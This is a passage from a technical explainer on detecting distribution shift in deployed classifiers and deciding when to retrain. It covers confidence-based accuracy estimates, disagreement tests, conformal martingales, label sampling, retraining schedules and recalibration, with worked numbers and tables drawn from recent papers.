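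### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Other methods try to estimate accuracy itself. If a classifier is well calibrated, its average confidence (the average probability it gives to its chosen class) equals its accuracy, but classifiers are often overconfident on unfamiliar data. Garg and colleagues proposed Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which uses the same confidences in a different way.

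Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 1,000 held-out source cases wrong, an error rate of 8%. The operator sorts the cases by confidence and finds the threshold that has the same number of cases below it, say 0.61. These 80 cases need not be the ones the classifier got wrong. The operator then applies the threshold to 5,000 unlabelled target cases. If 1,150 of them (23%) fall below 0.61, the estimated error rate is 23% and the estimated accuracy is 77%.

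ATC assumes that the threshold matching the error rate on the source also matches the error rate on the target. Garg and colleagues prove this for a simple model with one reliable feature and one shortcut, where the shift changes only how often the shortcut works. If the range of the reliable feature also shrinks, ATC overestimates accuracy. It also fails under pure concept shift. In the A and B example, the inputs and therefore the confidences stay the same, so ATC would still estimate 94% accuracy when the true accuracy was 84%.

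Garg and colleagues tested ATC on many image and text datasets, after recalibrating each classifier on source data. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of estimates from ATC, average confidence, and a disagreement method. The disagreement method trains two copies of the classifier from different random starts and uses how often they disagree as the estimated error rate. The "new subtypes" rows cover tests in which a class includes subtypes absent from training, as when a classifier learns "dog" from some breeds and is tested on others.

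| Target data | Average confidence | Two-copy disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate method in every row, but an average error of 11 or 18 points is too large for most monitoring. New subtypes are also a realistic change, since a park's cameras will photograph unfamiliar animals and new kinds of fraud will reach a fraud classifier.

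### A wider comparison of estimators

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such estimators on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it computed the correlation between the models' ranking by estimated performance and their ranking by true accuracy. It counted an estimator as effective if the correlation was above 0.7. The table shows results for two of the better estimators on six of the datasets. One of them, Agreement, predicts accuracy from how often different models give the same answer.

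| Target data | ATC | Agreement | Effective estimators, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Camera traps | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tumour slides | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Hair colour, blond men only | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays, ill women only | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets and ATC on 19. Most estimators did well on artificial corruptions, where researchers had usually tested them, but much worse on many natural shifts. On the tumour slides, Agreement tended to rank the worse models higher. It relies on a regular relationship between models' source and target results, which Miller and colleagues had found to be weak for these slides.

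The last two rows give results for a single group on which a shortcut fails. Most blond people in the training photographs were women, so models learned to use sex as a clue to hair colour and were confidently wrong about blond men, which made confidence a poor guide to accuracy. Yu and colleagues checked this explanation by testing five estimators separately on each category of an image collection where no such shortcut defined the groups, and found average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

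These results are more relevant to choosing a model than to monitoring one. An operator needs to know when one classifier's accuracy falls from one batch of data to the next, but the benchmark compares many models on the same data. Rank correlation also depends only on the order of the estimates, so an estimator could score 1 while overstating every model's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

### Training models to disagree

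Disagreement tests have a narrower aim, which is to find out whether the source data determines the right answers on the new inputs. In the earlier tumour example, a rule based on darkness and a rule based on crowding both classified every source patch correctly but disagreed on every target patch. Ginsberg and colleagues turned this situation into a test called Detectron:

1. Train a new classifier to give the correct labels on the source data and to disagree with the deployed classifier on a small batch of new inputs. Each disagreement gets a weight of 1/(m + 1), where m is the batch size, so all of them together count for less than one source example.
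2. Train further classifiers in the same way, each on the new inputs where no earlier one has disagreed. Record the share of the batch on which at least one classifier disagrees.
3. Repeat the procedure with a batch of held-out source inputs, and raise an alarm if disagreement is significantly higher on the new batch.

In the tumour example, Detectron would raise an alarm at the target hospital whether the deployed classifier used the right rule or the wrong one. An alarm therefore means that the source data no longer supports the classifier's answers, even though accuracy may not have fallen. Detectron also assumes that P(y|x) is unchanged, so it can't detect a concept shift that doesn't change the input distribution.

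The training step can also miss the disagreement it is meant to find. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that minimizing the loss functions used by Detectron and similar methods does not always maximize disagreement, even with unlimited data. The paper's corrected loss found more disagreement than existing losses in almost 80% of comparisons and made the test for harmful shifts more sensitive.

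Detectron needs the training data and must train new models at every check. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method designed to avoid both. D3M gives the network's last layer a probability distribution over outputs, from which it can draw many slightly different sets of predictions. Before deployment, it records the largest share of inputs in each batch of held-out source data on which any drawn set differs from the network's average prediction. In use, it computes the same number for each new batch and raises an alarm if the result is in, say, the top 10% of the recorded values.

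The table shows how often four methods detected a known harmful shift when given 10, 20 or 50 unlabelled inputs, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. The two-sample classifier is trained to tell source inputs from new ones.

| Method | Heart disease, other hospitals | Photographs collected again | Tumour slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron | 24%, 57%, 82% | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% |
| D3M | 38%, 25%, 69% | 40%, 45%, 74% | 89%, 93%, 99% |
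| Two-sample classifier | 15%, 51%, 98% | 3%, 4%, 4% | 11%, 59%, 59% |
| MMD with a learned similarity function | 9%, 12%, 27% | 24%, 10%, 5% | 42%, 62%, 69% |

D3M came close to Detectron on the slides with much less computation, but its results on the heart data were erratic, with a standard deviation of 19 to 33 points across ten runs. The table includes only harmful shifts, so a method that raised an alarm at any change would score well.

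Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M and other monitoring methods on hospital records, using a model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained the model on patients from before 2018 and applied it to each later half-year. This shift was harmless, since performance barely changed, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the other methods. They also trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with more and more patients outside that range. Performance fell clearly, and all of the methods detected the shift.

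The theory behind D3M is weaker than these results suggest, because it doesn't establish that an alarm means lower accuracy. It proves that an idealized D3M detects harmful shifts, but it defines a shift as harmful if some model that is accurate on the source data disagrees more with the deployed model on the new inputs. A real loss of accuracy implies a harmful shift in this sense if P(y|x) is unchanged and the model type can represent the true labelling rule. The proof of the converse requires disagreement to rise by at least twice a bound on the total variation distance between the old and new data. No real shift can meet that condition, because the disagreement rate can't change by more than the total variation distance.

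### A running bet against "nothing has changed"

An operator who repeats a test every day will sooner or later get a false alarm. Conformal test martingales limit the chance of ever getting one, however long the monitor runs. They work like a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the data has changed:

1. Give each new case a score for how strange it is.
2. Let p be the share of reference cases with a higher score, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
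3. Before seeing each p, bet on whether it will be low or high. A bet on "low" multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p, so p = 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and p = 0.9 by 0.6.

As long as nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1 and the bets are fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the money ever reaching c units is then at most 1/c. If more than 1% of gamblers reached 100 units and stopped there, gamblers would end up with more than 1 unit on average, which is impossible with fair bets. An alarm set at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding falsely, a guarantee that DDM lacks.

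Suppose every new case after a shift is stranger than the typical reference case, so p is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. A gambler who always bets on "low" will reach 100 units after about 21 cases. Real betting strategies take longer because they have to learn which way to bet.

The strangeness score determines what the martingale can detect and whether it needs labels. A score based on the probability the classifier gave to the true class requires a label for every case, while one based on the distance to the nearest reference input requires no labels but can detect only changes in the inputs.

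### Tolerating mild shifts with WATCH

An ordinary martingale eventually raises an alarm over any change that affects its scores, including harmless ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by running two martingales side by side, one on labelled cases and one on inputs alone. When the input martingale passes a threshold, WATCH starts reweighting the reference cases to match the new mix of inputs, using a classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new ones. From then on, the martingale on labelled cases tests a weaker claim, that P(y|x) is unchanged and the weights are correct.

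The two martingales together indicate the type of shift. If only the input martingale reacts, the covariate shift is mild and the reweighting has corrected for it. If both react, the covariate shift is too extreme to correct. If only the labelled martingale reacts, the cause is concept shift. The scheme has no category for both kinds of shift at once, so it would classify a concept shift that came with new inputs as an extreme covariate shift.

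Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH's tolerance by brightening some of the photographs given to an image classifier. When the brightening was slight and affected fewer than half of the images, an ordinary martingale raised an alarm but WATCH did not. WATCH raised one only when the brightening was severe and affected 70% of the images.

On three regression tasks, WATCH detected concept shifts after an average of 116 to 190 cases. An older method that tracks how often the true value falls outside a predicted range took 537 to 803 cases with the same 1% limit on false alarms. The ordinary martingale was about as fast as WATCH, so WATCH's added tolerance did not delay detection.

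WATCH still needs labels, though. The labelled martingale needs one for every case it bets on, so if fraud labels take 90 days to arrive, its alarm will be at least 90 days late. Only the input martingale works immediately, and it can't distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. The limit on false alarms also assumes that the weights are exactly right once reweighting starts, but in practice WATCH has to estimate them.

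### Shifts after a long quiet period

Conformal martingales can be slow to react to a shift when a classifier has run normally for a long time. Many of them add each new case to the reference set, so after a shift the new kind of case gradually starts to look normal. An earlier 2026 method keeps the reference set fixed, but a finite reference set only approximates the true distribution, so the method has to compensate by slightly reducing the payoff of every bet. If it bets steadily through thousands of normal cases, the martingale's value falls and has to recover after the shift.

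*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, October 2026) proposes dividing the starting money among many gamblers. A new gambler starts betting at each case and holds its share in cash until then, so the one who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. Later gamblers get smaller shares, but the shares shrink slowly enough that the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period before the shift. Liu and colleagues prove that no method with the same lifetime limit on false alarms can avoid logarithmic growth. The operator only has to choose the false-alarm limit and a confidence level for the reference set.

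In a test on photographs without labels, the method scored each image by how spread out a classifier's predicted probabilities were. The first 8,000 images were clean, and the rest were severely corrupted. With 1,000 reference images, the median delay in detecting the change was 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method with a fixed reference set.

The fee makes small shifts undetectable. With 1,000 reference cases and 95% confidence in them, the average p has to move more than about 0.04 away from 0.5 before any steady bet becomes profitable. A change that raised some scores and lowered others, leaving the average p at 0.5, would probably also go undetected. The method doesn't distinguish harmful changes in the score from harmless ones, so a faster alarm is no more likely to indicate harm.

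### What a small sample of fresh labels buys

A random sample of new labels avoids the impossibility result because it measures errors directly. Suppose a classifier used to be 90% accurate, and staff label 100 random recent cases and investigate if the classifier got 84 or fewer right. If accuracy is still 90%, the chance of a false alarm is about 4%, which means about two false alarms a year if staff repeat the check every week. If accuracy has fallen to 80%, the chance of detecting the fall is about 87%, whatever kind of shift caused it. If accuracy has fallen only to 87%, the chance of detecting the fall is less than one in four.

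Choosing which cases to label can make an estimate of the error rate more precise. Suppose a classifier assigns high confidence to 9,000 of 10,000 cases and is wrong on 1% of them, and assigns low confidence to the other 1,000 and is wrong on 40%. Its overall error rate is 4.9%. An estimate from 100 random labels has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. If staff instead label 65 cases from the high-confidence group and 35 from the low-confidence group, and weight the results by the size of each group, the standard deviation is 1.4 points. A random sample of all cases would need about 240 labels to match that.

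*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) also varies the chance of selection within each group, so that likely errors are selected more often. Marsigli proves that under mild conditions this combination is more precise than either technique alone, and finds that it can help even when the guesses about likely errors are rough.

Drift can make those guesses badly wrong. If the classifier started getting 20% of the confident cases wrong, the estimate from the 65 and 35 split would have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 from labeling randomly chosen cases. The estimate would still be correct on average, and it would show a large rise in errors.

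Staff can also combine a few labels with the classifier's predictions on the unlabelled cases to estimate its error rate. Suppose the predicted probabilities imply an error rate of 6% overall and 5% in the labelled sample, where the true rate is 12%. Adding the 7-point difference to the overall figure gives an estimate of 13%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds a monitor from this kind of combination. It notes that monitors without labels can guarantee a limit on false alarms only by making assumptions about the classifier's calibration.

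Checking every class separately takes many more labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return a list of plausible labels, which should include the true one at least 90% of the time for every class. Without target labels, a rule that guarantees this under any shift must make some lists longer than necessary. For 10 classes at 95% confidence, the paper's method needs at least 57 target labels per class before it can do better than putting a class on every list. For the 182 classes in the WILDS camera-trap data, it needs 85 per class, or about 15,500 in total.

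Those totals assume that staff can find examples of each class. If a species appears in one of every 1,000 pictures and staff label pictures at random, they will need to look at about 85,000 pictures to find 85 that show it.

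## When should a classifier be retrained, and on which data?

A classifier should be retrained when the extra errors from keeping a stale model outweigh the effort and risk of replacing it. Each retrain takes computing time, fresh labels and staff to check the new model, which may turn out worse than the old one. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself justify retraining.

### The best interval under steady drift

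Suppose a classifier handles 1,000 cases a day and each error costs £10. Its error rate is 5% just after training and rises by 0.01 percentage points a day. Retraining costs £5,000 and brings the rate back to 5%.

After t days, the classifier makes 0.1t more errors a day than when it was new, at a cost of t pounds. If the team retrains every T days, the extra errors cost T/2 pounds a day on average, and retraining costs 5,000/T pounds a day. The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, at T = 100 days, and is then £100 a day. In general,

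best interval = √(2 × cost of a retrain / daily rise in the daily cost of errors)

A rough estimate of the interval is good enough. Retraining every 50 days or every 200 would cost £125 a day, only 25% more than the best interval. The best interval is proportional to the square root of the cost of retraining, so a model that costs four times as much to retrain should be retrained half as often.

Late labels raise the cost but don't change the best retraining interval. If labels take 30 days to arrive, every new model is already 30 days out of date when it enters service, which adds £30 a day for any interval T.

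If a sudden change raises the error rate by two points and the rate stays there, the extra errors cost £200 a day, so a retrain pays for itself in 25 days. Retraining wastes money if the change will reverse sooner than that.

Both calculations assume that retraining removes the extra errors. If the new cases are harder for any classifier, newer training data won't help. A team can check by training a candidate on recent data and comparing it with the old model on the same held-out recent cases, but by then it has already done much of the work of retraining.

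### Forecasting the two costs

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, drop the assumption of steady drift. They divide time into periods, with a choice between retraining and keeping the current model in each, and minimize

α × (number of retrains) + sum over all periods of the error rate of the model in use

Here α is the cost of a retrain divided by the cost of misclassifying every case in one period. In the example above, with 30-day periods, α is 5,000/300,000, or about 0.017. A retrain is worthwhile if the reductions in error rate over the coming periods add up to more than 1.7 percentage points.

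The error rates of future models are unknown, so Regol and colleagues forecast them, using a method they call UPF:

1. Train a model on each of several past periods, and test it on that period and the later ones.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts a model's error rate from its training period, the test period, the gap between them and summary measures of how the data has shifted.
3. Put a probability distribution around each forecast, including the forecasts for models that nobody has trained yet.
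4. Work out the distribution of total future cost if the team retrains now and if it waits, assuming that it follows the same rule later. Retrain if doing so gives the lower 95th percentile.

Comparing the options by their 95th percentile cost instead of their median cost penalizes an option whose cost is hard to predict. The team refits the regression with the new results after each period.

Regol and colleagues compared UPF with three drift detectors, each run at two sensitivities, that triggered a retrain at every alarm. They also tested three versions of CARA, a method from Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023). CARA estimates a "staleness cost" from the old model's errors on new data similar to users' queries. According to Regol and colleagues, it assumes that the task stays equally difficult over time.

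The table shows total cost summed over a range of α, from free retraining to the point where even the best schedule never retrains. Lower is better, and the last column is the best schedule in hindsight.

| Data | UPF | Best other method | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.578 | 2.715 (CARA) | 2.422 |
| Flight delays | 2.287 | 2.275 (CARA) | 2.230 |
| Fake Yelp reviews | 0.1293 | 0.1294 (CARA) | 0.1275 |
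| Top-rated game reviews | 0.3189 | 0.3202 (CARA) | 0.3170 |
| Camera traps | 3.050 | 3.737 (ADWIN) | 2.497 |
| Synthetic covariate shift | 0.3829 | 0.3841 (CARA) | 0.3724 |
| Synthetic concept drift | 0.0668 | 0.0726 (CARA) | 0.0627 |

UPF was the best method on six of the seven datasets, not on all seven as stated in the paper's abstract. Its lead was less than 0.5% on three of those six. The largest lead, 18% on camera traps, comes from only three trials.

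On the electricity data, UPF retrained less when the cost of retraining was higher, averaging 0.1 retrains when α was 0.9 and 2.5 when it was 0.1. The detectors don't use cost, so ADWIN retrained about once in both cases. But when α was 0.1, the best schedule in hindsight had 5.6 retrains and an accuracy of 83%, while UPF reached 75%. The comparison did not include retraining in every period. The published costs imply that there were eight periods, so if retraining in each one had also reached 83%, it would have cost about 2.16, slightly less than UPF's 2.24. A forecast may therefore not be worthwhile when the cost of retraining is low.

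### Schedules and triggers on a limited budget

Dasari compared simpler policies in 3,933 simulated runs. Each policy had a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrains for the whole stream. A new model entered service only after a delay, usually of 11 to 520 examples, during which the old model stayed in use and no other retrain could start. There were four policies:

- Schedule: spread the retrains evenly over the stream.
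- Error threshold: retrain when the recent error rate passes a fixed level. On the synthetic data, this was 27% over the last 200 examples.
- ADWIN: retrain when ADWIN, applied to the errors, signals a change.
- No retraining.

Dasari tested the policies on a synthetic stream of 10,000 examples and on streams of 50,000 built from records of network intrusions and loan defaults, with drift starting halfway through. In half of the experimental conditions, the linear classifier changed only when it was retrained, and in the other half it also updated itself after every labelled example. The table gives average accuracy after the drift began.

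| Data and learning mode | Schedule | Error threshold | ADWIN | No retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, frozen | 65.8% | 61.1% | 58.1% | 50.5% |
| Intrusions, frozen | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 28.7% |
| Loans, frozen | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 48.9% |
| Synthetic, updated | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.2% | 77.4% |
| Intrusions, updated | 95.7% | 96.2% | 96.1% | 96.0% |
| Loans, updated | 70.2% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 71.5% |

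For frozen classifiers, scheduled retraining was the best policy on all three datasets. With incremental updating, the choice of policy hardly mattered, and never retraining did as well as any other policy. None of 54 comparisons between policies met Dasari's standard for a practical difference (more than two points, and a large enough effect relative to the variation between runs), compared with 44 of 54 for frozen classifiers. The updated classifier had already adapted by the time a policy triggered retraining.

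The error threshold failed because it used up the budget too early. With short delays, it triggered an average of 11.7 retrains before the drift and none afterwards. Dasari attributes the early retrains to noise, and a short calculation supports this. The normal error rate was 23.8%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points when measured over 200 examples, so chance alone would push the measured rate above the 27% threshold about one time in seven. A higher threshold or a longer window would have prevented many of these false alarms.

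Under abrupt drift, the threshold policy's accuracy rose from 49.3% with the shortest of the three main delays to 71.7% with the longest. The policy could not start another retrain while it waited for a new model, so the longer delay left some of the budget for later. A team could get the same benefit without a slow pipeline by setting a minimum time between retrains.

ADWIN, by contrast, triggered too few retrains under gradual drift because the error rate never changed sharply enough. A frozen classifier with ADWIN used only 30% of its budget, and long delays blocked some of the few retrains it did trigger. But on the fraud data that Dasari left out of the main tests, ADWIN used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial runs.

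The triggers may also have done badly because a retrain just after a sudden change uses recent examples that are mostly from before the change, so the new model learns the old rule again. A schedule will replace that model at the next retrain, but a policy that has used all its retrains has to keep it.

Long delays can also waste scheduled retrains. If a team schedules 20 retrains over 10,000 examples, one is due every 500 examples. If each retrain takes 520 examples to enter service, it blocks the next one, and the team gets only about ten.

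The triggers did slightly better under recurring drift, with the correct rule switching back and forth every 1,000 examples. These are the results for frozen classifiers on the synthetic data:

| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

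Dasari attributes this to timing, since a trigger responds soon after each switch, while a schedule matches the switches only by chance. The schedule's timing may have been especially bad in this test. A budget of 10 means one retrain every 1,000 examples, which is exactly the interval between switches. If the two coincided, each new model would have learned the rule that had just stopped applying. The threshold's 4.1-point lead over the schedule was also not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

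These results are limited because Dasari used one linear classifier, which can relearn a simple rule quickly, and assumed that each label arrives immediately after the prediction. Even the real data had partly artificial drift, because Dasari added abrupt, gradual and recurring patterns to it. An accuracy of 28.7% on a two-class task is far below chance, and natural drift is rarely so severe. However, scheduled forests also often beat classifiers with detectors in the Window Dilemma experiments, which supports the case for schedules over triggers.

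### Trying out a new model before adopting it

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a more careful procedure in a setting where labels arrive late. It retrains the classifier only if a detector has signalled drift, at least 70% of the examples in the training window have labels, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If the detector has signalled drift but either of the other conditions fails, the procedure alerts the staff. The training window starts at the estimated date of the change, so that the classifier doesn't relearn the old rule.

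Each new model then goes through a trial. It handles 20% of cases at first and later all of them, while the old model makes predictions in the background. The procedure restores the old model if the new one does clearly worse, or if the incoming data looks corrupted. To adopt the new model, it requires

(cases only the new model got right − cases only the old model got right) / √(total of both) ≥ 1

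If the new model alone was right on 60 cases and the old one alone on 40, the result is 20/10 = 2, and the new model stays in use. A split of 52 to 48 gives 0.4, and the old model goes back into use.

With the default settings, labels arrive 800 examples late, so the procedure can't retrain until 2,690 examples after the drift begins. The trial adds another 3,700. If the data changes again within those 6,390 examples, the new model is out of date before the procedure adopts it.

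Sadeghian and colleagues expected the procedure to match or beat simpler policies everywhere, but it did not. They tested it on eight real streams and five partly artificial streams made from them. When the cost of retraining was low, policies that retrained frequently did better, though not by a statistically significant margin. When the cost was higher, the procedure beat scheduled retraining, detector-triggered retraining and no retraining on four of the 13 streams, in each case only within a limited range of costs. If a retrain cost no more than a single error, skipping the trial gave better results on 11 of the 13. The procedure did avoid many unnecessary retrains. Before the real drift, it retrained an eighth to a third as often as the detector-triggered policy. The score treats all errors alike, so a hospital that fears a few very harmful ones may still want a trial.

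### Recent data, all data or weighted data

In the worked example of concept shift, the share of A inputs that are positive falls from 90% to 40%, so the best label for A changes from positive to negative. A team that has 1,000 old A cases and trains on everything needs more than 4,000 new ones before negatives outnumber positives in the combined data. If the team trains only on new cases, 100 are usually enough to get the right label.

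Old data is more useful when the change is small. Suppose a team wants to estimate the frequency of a class that makes up about half of the cases. With 100 recent cases, the estimate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the team uses 10,000 older cases from a time when the frequency was 3 points different, the typical error is slightly more than 3 points, so the older data is better. With 1,000 recent cases, the standard deviation is 1.6 points, and the recent data is better.

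Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, turn this trade-off into a formula. They treat each period's distribution as a random disturbance of a common baseline. If βₖ is the training weight on data from k periods ago, the expected extra error in the next period is proportional to

E[(W_next − Σ βₖWₖ)²] + Σ βₖ²rₖ

W describes how a period departs from the baseline, and rₖ is larger when period k has fewer examples. The first term is the mismatch between the weighted past and the next period. The second is the noise from having limited data, which is smallest when the weight is spread over many examples. Three common practices are the best choice under different conditions:

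- If noise from small samples matters most, pool all the data equally.
- If drift matters most and each period depends directly only on the one before, put extra weight on the latest period and spread the rest evenly.
- If drift matters most and the effects of past disturbances also carry over, let the weights shrink exponentially with age, again with a small even share for all periods.

Jeong and colleagues refitted the last layer of networks trained on the yearbook photos, weighting the data with a mix of these three patterns. Accuracy on portraits after 1970 rose for 10 of 11 training methods, including from 80.9% to 84.0% for standard training. They don't report refitting with equal weights, so part of the gain may come from the refitting itself. In a test on stock market volatility, weights estimated from the data beat both equal weights and a window of the latest ten weeks. They did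 no better than exponential weights with a well-chosen rate of decay, so that simpler method is probably a sensible default.

The theory covers changes that have no pattern. If the data has a trend or a seasonal cycle, developers should model that first, for example by adding the month as an input.

### Forgetting

Incremental updating also favours recent data. Each update adjusts the model to reduce its error on the newest examples, and the basic method has no step to preserve its accuracy on older ones. Similarly, in a running average that moves 1% of the way towards each new value, an old value has less than 1% of its original weight after 500 more values. When a neural network loses earlier abilities through later training, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

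Forgetting is harmless, or even useful, if the old data will never return. It is a problem for a clinic that sends a mobile scanner to the same villages every summer, because by June the classifier may have had nine months of updates on scans from other machines. The clinic could mix stored summer scans into each update, penalize large changes to the model, or save a copy each September and restore it the next summer. The Wild-Time results showed that the simplest updating method can help on one task and seriously harm performance on another, so the clinic should also keep a test set of old cases.

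Full retraining can cause forgetting too if the training window is short. In Dasari's loan data, the incrementally updated classifier scored 71.5% with no retraining and 70.2% with scheduled retraining. Dasari attributes the drop to retraining on a small set of recent loans, which briefly discarded what the classifier had learned from earlier ones.

### Retraining with few labels

A team that can label only a small share of new cases must choose which ones to label. In *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize 21 types of internet-connected device, such as smart speakers and cameras, from their network traffic. They used data from the last three months of 2021 and tested the classifier on 3.4 million connections from the next two years. Without updates, its F1 score fell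 progressively from mid-2022, then partly recovered in late 2023 as some devices' behaviour became easier to recognize again.

Azizi and colleagues then retrained the classifier every week on all the labels collected so far. They chose which connections to label in several ways:

| Connections labelled | Share labelled | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Those flagged by a drift detector | 2.66% | 0.917 |
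| Random, as many as the detector flagged | 10.15% | 0.965 |
| Random, fixed share | 0.1% | 0.897 |
| Those with the lowest confidence | 0.1% | 0.885 |
| Random, more when the detector flagged more | 0.083% | 0.893 |

Labelling the 2.66% of connections that the detector flagged recovered much but not all of the lost performance. The detector checks each feature separately and flags a connection if any value is unusual for the device type that the classifier predicted, so it misses misclassified connections whose values all look normal for the wrongly predicted device. When one smart speaker's traffic changed in late July 2022, its F1 score fell from 0.938 to 0.446 in a week. The flagged connections covered only some of the new patterns, so retraining on them didn't help, and the score was 0.389 the following week.

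Patterns that the detector missed never got labels, so neither the classifier nor the detector could learn them, and the detector kept missing them. Random sampling covered the new patterns more evenly.

The first two rows aren't a fair comparison, because the random sample used almost four times as many labels. In the second row, the detector was also learning from the random labels, so it flagged more connections. The fixed 0.1% sample is stronger evidence for random sampling. It used only about 33 labels a week, yet its F1 score was just 0.02 below that of the detector's choices, which used 27 times as many. It also beat choosing the least confident cases with the same number of labels.

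Azizi and colleagues recommend using the detector to decide how many cases to label and choosing the cases at random. Their evidence for using the detector is weaker than their evidence for choosing at random. Adjusting the number to the detector's flags gave an F1 score of 0.893, compared with 0.880 when the weekly number was set at random, but it used about 65% more labels. They didn't test a fixed share of 0.083%.

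### When decisions determine the labels

In many uses, the classifier's decisions determine which cases get labels. A lender, for example, learns whether a loan is repaid only if it grants the loan. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) lists feedback from model-driven decisions among the causes of drift, and its data consists entirely of granted loans.

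When a classifier's decisions determine which outcomes are observed, some of its mistakes become permanent. Suppose a lender rejects anyone with a predicted default risk above 20%. If the model predicts a 10% risk for a group of applicants whose true risk is 30%, the lender will grant the loans, see the defaults and correct the model at the next retrain. If the model predicts 30% for a group whose true risk is 10%, the lender will reject them all and never find out that the prediction was wrong. Retraining more often or reweighting the data doesn't help, because the training data contains nobody from that group.

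Decisions based on a model's predictions can also change the outcomes used to retrain it. Suppose a hospital model correctly predicts a 40% risk of death for some patients, doctors give them extra treatment, and only 20% die. A model retrained on those outcomes will predict a 20% risk for similar patients. If doctors then withhold the extra treatment because the risk looks low, 40% will die. The retrained model's prediction was accurate for patients who received the extra treatment, but the doctors needed to know the risk without it.

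A lender can get the missing repayment labels by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject. If it approves 2% of them, each of those loans should count 50 times in training, because it represents 50 such applicants. Defaults on these loans cost money, and estimates based on a few heavily weighted loans are imprecise. A hospital usually can't withhold treatment at random, but it can record who was treated so that developers don't mistake the effect of treatment for low risk.

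### When recalibration is enough

Recalibration keeps the model and changes only how its scores translate into probabilities. It is enough when the model still ranks cases well but its probabilities have become too high or too low. For example, the intensive care model that Liberski and colleagues tested still ranked patients well but predicted too many deaths in the last group. Multiplying every patient's predicted odds of death by 0.82 would have corrected most of the error. A hospital could estimate that factor with a standard error of roughly 10% from about 500 recent patients, far fewer than it would need to refit a model with 37 characteristics.

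If the predictions are also too extreme or not extreme enough, the team needs to estimate a slope too. With more data, it can use isotonic regression, which fits any curve that never decreases as the score rises. None of these methods can improve the ranking, because a case with a higher score never gets a lower probability.

Rahman and Tabassum showed the difference by training a model on loans issued before 2010 and applying it to loans issued in each year from 2010 to 2018. Calibration error is in percentage points.

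| Policy | AUC | Calibration error | Retrains | Recalibrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 | 0 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 2.5 | 9 | 0 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 3.2 | 1 | 2 |

Yearly recalibration improved the probabilities almost as much as yearly retraining, but did not change the AUC. Recalibration might be enough for a lender that only needs to forecast its total losses, but one that has to choose between applicants would benefit from retraining.

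The triggered policy, which responds to shifts in the inputs and to poor performance, got over 60% of the gain in AUC with a single retrain. However, Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds using the same nine years on which they tested it, so a lender could not have known them in advance. They also assumed that every loan's outcome is known by the end of the year it was issued, but many loans take years to mature. With realistic delays, both retraining policies would have had to use older loans. The original model was trained on only two and a half years of loans, so some of the gain from retraining may come from more data rather than newer data.

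Before choosing recalibration, a team should check whether the model's error is the same for different kinds of case. Suppose the model gives a 20% risk to every applicant in two equally large groups, and the true risk has risen to 40% in one group and stayed at 20% in the other. Recalibration will give both groups 30%, which is wrong for each, and separating the groups requires retraining.
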